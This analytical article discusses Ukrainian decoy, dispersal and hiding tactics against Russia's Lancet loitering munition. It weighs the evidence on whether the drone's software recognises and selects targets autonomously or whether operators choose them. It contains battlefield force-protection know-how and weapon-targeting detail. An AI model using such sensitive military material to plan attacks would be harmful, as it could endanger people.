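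Decoys can increase the risk to a well-hidden gun. Suppose a Russian crew would find and attack the gun one day in five if it stood alone. If three decoys nearby attract a closer search, and the crew finds all four objects and launches one Lancet at one of them at random, the risk to the gun rises from 20 to 25 percent. An anonymous decoy maker told Ukrainska Pravda that indiscriminate use of decoys could lead the Russians to scout more thoroughly instead of simply firing at them.

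The same person said military experts believe proper use of decoys can cut equipment losses by 30 to 50 percent. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* gives a similar figure, a 50 percent reduction in damage with three decoys for every real item, but takes it from a general press article on decoys. Neither figure comes with data from Ukraine, so both are closer to informed guesses than measurements.

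### False positions

Commanders can avoid drawing attention to the real gun by placing decoys away from it, so that a Russian crew studying the decoys closely is searching the wrong area. Taran and colleagues advise setting up false firing positions 1 to 3 km from the real ones. They recommend that troops occasionally fire from these positions, use radios there, leave signs of daily life and move the dummy guns around.

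A false position 2 km from the real gun gives less protection against a Lancet than against artillery. Shells aimed at the false position are unlikely to land on the gun, but a Lancet cruising at 100 km/h covers the distance in a little over a minute. If the operator recognises the dummy before the drone dives, there may still be time to look for the real gun.

In The Cove's account, Ukrainian crews place decoys near M777s that are firing. This contradicts the handbook less than it seems to. A decoy beside a gun that hasn't fired mostly adds to the risk of discovery, but once the gun has fired, the Russians may already know roughly where it is, and a decoy nearby gives them a second thing to find.

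The M270 strike in 2024 shows how a false position can work, although the weapon was a missile rather than a Lancet. According to Army Recognition, the Russians watched a real launcher fire, lost sight of it, and then found a decoy a few kilometres away that they took for the same vehicle.

### Dispersal, movement and hiding

Taran and colleagues also recommend spreading equipment out, changing positions regularly and moving a gun within its position after every fire mission. Crews should fire from tree lines or clearings and cover their vehicle tracks with soil, snow or cut branches. Ammunition should be delivered unseen because, the handbook says, Lancet crews look for places where shells seem to be piling up. Green shell boxes, for example, attract them.

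Dispersal used to protect guns partly because firing on a single howitzer was often not worth the risk of revealing a Russian battery. The Cove argues that the Lancet has changed this, since a crew can attack one gun with a fairly cheap drone without exposing any artillery. Spreading guns out still helps, because one gun is easier to hide than a battery and a single attack is less likely to damage several.

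The advice to move after firing has become less reliable. In early 2023 Oryx wrote that a Lancet was much less likely to hit a target that moved away, because it was not designed for moving targets. Later that year The Cove warned that a Lancet could follow a vehicle along a road and was most likely to hit a crew changing position or heading for a hiding place. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* also reports that guns risked attack as they relocated. When Russian forces crossed the border near Kharkiv in May 2024, many of the howitzers and vehicles that Ukraine sent as reinforcements were caught in the open or on transporters. LostArmour recorded 108 Lancet strikes in the region that month.

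Even the handbook does not always favour movement. If a drone is already overhead, it tells crews to leave the vehicle and run 50 to 100 metres rather than try to drive away.

For towed guns, The Cove bases the choice between staying and moving on the main threat. Where Russian artillery is unlikely to fire back but Lancets are common, the crew should stay put after a mission, go quiet and repair any camouflage that the firing disturbed. Where both threats are serious, the crew has to move, but it should vary its routes and avoid roads that drones are likely to be watching. Fire missions should be short in either case, so infantry who may need hours of covering fire would instead get a heavy opening barrage followed by occasional shelling.

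*The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* describes a compromise that Ukrainian crews had found by 2024. They kept the gun in a "cold" hide between missions and moved it to one of several "hot" hides to fire. Russian drones were watching for muzzle flashes, and using several hot hides made it harder for them to find the gun by waiting over one spot, though moving between hides was still dangerous.

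## What decoy strikes suggest about the Lancet's target recognition

Decoy strikes are a poor test of whether the Lancet can find targets by itself, as its makers have advertised since at least 2021. When a Lancet hits a dummy howitzer, the dummy may have fooled the people watching the reconnaissance video, the Lancet's operator, or software on the drone, and the strike looks much the same in each case.

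### Target lock and target recognition

An operator has to start a target lock by marking an object on the screen. The software then finds the same patch of the picture in each new frame and keeps the drone pointed at it. It doesn't have to identify the object, so it can follow a plywood howitzer as easily as a real one.

Target recognition software identifies objects automatically, usually after training on many labelled pictures. It may only help the operator, for example by displaying "tank" next to a vehicle on the screen. A more independent weapon would also use it to choose what to attack. In *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, a 2022 commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen notes that American defence policy reserves the term "autonomous weapon system" for weapons that select targets as well as engage them. A Javelin missile steers itself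 but doesn't qualify, because a soldier picks the target.

An observer can mistake a target lock for target recognition. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) explains that drones with this kind of machine vision can keep homing on a target after losing contact with the operator, but cannot tell targets apart on their own. A person could therefore choose the object and the Lancet could finish the attack by itself.

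### What the makers have claimed

The 2021 TASS report in Air Recognition calls the Lancet "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target". Allen quoted the same sentence a year later and took it as marketing for a weapon that customers could also fly by remote control, as Russian forces had done in Syria.

ZALA made a stronger claim in July 2023, when the state channel Rossiya-1 toured its factory and showed Izdelie-53 ("product 53"), a newer model that folds into a launch tube. The chief designer, Aleksandr Zakharov, said ZALA had already tested it on the battlefield "in fully autonomous mode, without the involvement of humans". According to the Kyiv Independent, ZALA also claimed that swarms of several dozen could find targets, rank them and divide them among themselves. The programme showed the drones folded in their tubes and one blurry launch, but the flight was an animation.

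Zakharov also said on television that month that the drone used specific algorithms, not artificial intelligence, according to Israel Noticias's Spanish retelling of a Forbes article by David Hambling. The two statements are compatible, since a weapon can choose targets by fairly simple rules. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, for example, searches for radar emissions and attacks their source.

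In October 2023 Russian Telegram channels posted what they called the first combat use of Izdelie-53, an attack on a Czech-made rocket launcher. On screen, a box surrounded the launcher and the words "Target locked" appeared. The Kyiv Independent took this to imply that the drone had found the target itself. Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone*, which draws on the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, reports that the operator held the launcher inside a large square frame before a green border and the message appeared. That order is consistent with the drone locking onto an object that a person had chosen. The drone also seemed to be an ordinary Lancet with new software, because it had two sets of X-shaped wings and Izdelie-53 has one.

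ZALA's later descriptions vary with the audience. Novichkov (2025), in *IDEX 2025*, reported that the export version at an Abu Dhabi arms fair had "AI elements" that automatically searched for and identified priority targets. In August 2025 ZALA's press service told Russian readers that targeting was now fully automatic, but its explanation, carried by the news site www1.ru, described a target lock, in which the operator points to an object and the Lancet holds it. ZALA's *Russian Defense Ministry*, which relays the ministry's account, calls the guidance "semiautomatic".

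A Lancet crew chief with the call sign Arbalet gave a similar account to the Russian defence ministry in 2026, in remarks that ZALA published. He said that the crew captures the target, the artificial intelligence captures it too, and the crew then presses "combat mode". He put the chance of a hit after that at 99.9 percent. www1.ru's *Striking Spear* (2026) shortened this to say that the drones had received AI and their hit efficiency had reached 99.9 percent, omitting the crew's role in choosing the target.

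Other publications have repeated the claim of autonomy as fact, but repeating it adds no evidence. The OECD's *Russian AI-Enabled Lancet Drone Causes Destruction in Ukraine Conflict*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, says the drone recognises and autonomously attacks targets. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) says it "independently identifies and crashes into targets".

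### What outsiders have found

Andrii Yusov, a spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence, said on 3 November 2023 that there was no evidence of mass use of Izdelie-53 and that nobody could verify the Russian claims about it. But he confirmed that Russia was using improved Lancets. His statement does not rule out a few trials, which is all Zakharov had claimed.

The hardware is better documented. In *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, a report for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, Faragasso reviewed published images of recovered drones. One drone contained a Jetson TX2, a small Nvidia computer designed to run AI programs. Faragasso writes that this lets the Lancet seek and track objects autonomously, but photographs of parts can't establish that much, because the computer could run target-lock software, recognition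 software or both.

The lock had problems in its first months. In a video dated 29 January 2024, a Lancet locked onto a CV-90 infantry fighting vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Two weeks later Hambling reported that the "Target locked" message had disappeared from recent videos and concluded that ZALA had withdrawn the software. Three specialists consulted for Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* thought he was probably right. One of them, Alexander Kott, former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, doubted that independent confirmation was possible. The article adds that video alone can't show whether the software was steering the drone or only highlighting the target for the operator.

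The best public sign of recognition software appeared soon afterwards. SOFX's *Russia's Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities*, published on 1 March 2024, reports that Lancet displays had begun to show the names of vehicles, such as the 2S1 howitzer and the Leopard 2 tank, instead of the general lock message. Unless the operator or a video editor added the names, software was probably identifying the vehicles. However, scout drones were still finding the targets first, so the software may only have confirmed a target that a person had already chosen.

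The most useful recent assessment comes from Ukraine's Main Intelligence Directorate, which published a list of components from the Lancet and another drone, the Scalpel, in March 2026. ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026) reports the directorate's view that an operator guides both drones in real time, and adds that Russia is trying to give the Lancet "elements of autonomous targeting" using Jetson modules. The directorate's statement about human operators is more credible because it publishes these lists to encourage tighter sanctions, and so has a reason to emphasise American AI chips instead.

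### What a decoy strike can show

A decoy may need to fool only one person, because the same operator can fly both the reconnaissance drone and the Lancet. An operator with the call sign Bliznets said in a January 2025 interview, reprinted by ZALA (2026), that he could do this from one control station. Someone who has already mistaken a dummy for a howitzer on the reconnaissance video may not look very critically at the video from the Lancet. Recognition software, if the Lancet has any, might label the object, approve the attack or choose the target.

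If a person selected a decoy and a Lancet hit it, the decoy fooled that person and no software prevented the attack. The strike doesn't show that software chose the target, or even that the drone carried recognition software. If the drone had only a target lock, the lock worked as intended.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Lancets come across decoys 100 times, and that a person decides whether to attack in 80 cases and software decides in the other 20. If both mistake a decoy for a real target 60 percent of the time, people will order 48 strikes and software will order 12. Software then accounts for 20 percent of the 60 strikes, the same as its share of the 100 encounters, so knowing that a Lancet struck a decoy doesn't help us determine whether a person or software chose the target.

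The result changes only if people and software differ in how easily a decoy fools them:

| Invented case | Person accepts | Software accepts | Strikes chosen by people | Strikes chosen by software | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally easy to fool | 60% | 60% | 48 | 12 | 20% |
| Software somewhat easier to fool | 60% | 90% | 48 | 18 | 27% |
| Crude decoy that few people accept | 5% | 60% | 4 | 12 | 75% |

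Breaking Defense says decoys have deceived machine vision even better than they deceive people, which would put the Lancet in the second row. Even in that row, a strike on a decoy raises software's share by only seven percentage points. A strike is therefore weak evidence about software if the decoy could fool an experienced operator, but it could be much stronger evidence if the decoy is an obvious fake.

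The strikes on obvious decoys that Oryx noted may reflect an operator's decision rather than the Lancet's own target recognition. A decoy that looks obvious to an analyst who can pause the video may convince an operator who has a few seconds and a poor picture. An operator may also attack a doubtful object because the Lancet is already in the air and can't be used again.

The seven documented decoy strikes are also too early to show how well the software that puts vehicle names on the screen handles decoys. All seven came before the reports of those names, and at least five came before the first "Target locked" video. At most, they could provide evidence about earlier, unannounced software, which is a possibility because a Lancet that Ukraine displayed in March 2023 already carried the Jetson computer.

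Knowing how many decoys Lancets ignored would help in assessing their target recognition, but hardly anyone can count them. If the software or a person rejected nine decoys and accepted a tenth, the public record would probably contain only the strike on the tenth.

### The case that people choose the targets

In nearly all detailed accounts of how crews work, a person chooses the target. Arbalet's crew captures the target before pressing combat mode, and the operators in the January 2025 interviews search the reconnaissance video themselves and use a Lancet "if necessary". ZALA published both accounts, although it has a commercial interest in making the drone sound more independent. Its August 2025 explanation of "fully automatic" targeting also begins with an operator pointing at something.

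Ukrainian intelligence, which had access to wreckage, reached the same conclusion. Agreement between the two enemies is stronger evidence than either account alone, especially because both had reasons to exaggerate the drone's AI.

The shortage of trained Lancet operators that the Institute for the Study of War reported in 2025 also suggests that Lancets did not routinely choose their own targets. If they had, the shortage should have mattered less, although crews would still have needed training to launch the drones and fly the reconnaissance aircraft.

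On this reading, the documented strikes need no special explanation. Ukrainian troops designed the decoys to fool people, and they sometimes succeeded.

### The case for recognition software that decoys also fool

The other reading is that the Lancet can recognise types of vehicle, and the evidence for it is the Jetson computer and the vehicle names. ZALA could have built a simple target lock without such a capable computer, and a lock would work without distinguishing a 2S1 from a Leopard 2. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone specialist quoted by Israel Noticias, thought that attacking a known type of target would not take very complex processing once the software had recognised it.

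ZALA has also had time to improve the software. Allen argued in 2022 that the main obstacle to military recognition software was a lack of suitable training pictures, and that the war gave Russia its best chance to collect them. Thousands of Lancet attacks since then have produced a large supply of footage, some of which must show decoys that Russian crews took for real weapons. If ZALA trained its software on that footage with the crews' labels, the software would learn the same mistakes, and a decoy could then fool both it and the operator.

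Russia has probably already used an autonomous attack drone, the V2U, in combat, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Ukrainian engineers found that intercepted V2Us lacked the communication parts an operator would need to control them but had computers able to run recognition software. This makes ZALA's ambitions more believable, though it doesn't show that the Lancet has the same abilities.

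The most interesting recent case is the Lancet that reached Kyiv on 16 March 2026, far beyond the drone's usual operating area near the front. In TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes it as an autonomous drone that searches for targets using stored images and needs no control signal. The intelligence directorate had identified the wreckage in the same release as its general statement about real-time operators, and said only that it might indicate an upgrade. The distance alone does not show that the drone was autonomous, because a better radio link could also explain the longer flight.

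The evidence that the Lancet has some recognition software is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that the software chooses targets is weak. Human selection remains the better explanation for the known decoy strikes. The two explanations could both be partly right if the software labels an object and a person decides whether to attack it.

### Evidence that would settle it

A strike would be better evidence that the Lancet can recognize targets itself if the drone lost its video link, or never had one, before anyone could have picked the object it hit. If the link failed later, the operator could already have marked the target, and the drone could have used a lock to finish the attack. The drone's own video couldn't show a strike without a link, since it would stop when the link did, but Ukrainian recordings of its radio signals might show when the link was lost.

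Recovered software would be better evidence than decoy strikes. It could show whether the drone carries recognition software, which objects that software can recognize, and whether recognizing one can start an attack without the operator's approval. The published examinations mostly list chips, which isn't enough to settle these questions. Lancets caught intact in nets are the most likely source of the software, although ZALA may have encrypted it or set it to erase itself.

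Mistakes that no human observer would make could also be evidence that the Lancet's software chooses targets, but only if they concern the choice of target. The Lancet's swerve from the CV-90 to a pile of debris suggests that software was steering at the end, but it does not show that software had chosen the CV-90. Stronger evidence would be a drone picking out debris that nobody had marked, or repeated attacks on scrap that no trained operator would mistake for a gun.

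Footage of the Lancet's display showing a vehicle's name beside a decoy would also be valuable, because it would prove that the decoy had fooled the software if the software had supplied the name. Analysts would still need to know whether the operator had marked the decoy before the name appeared.
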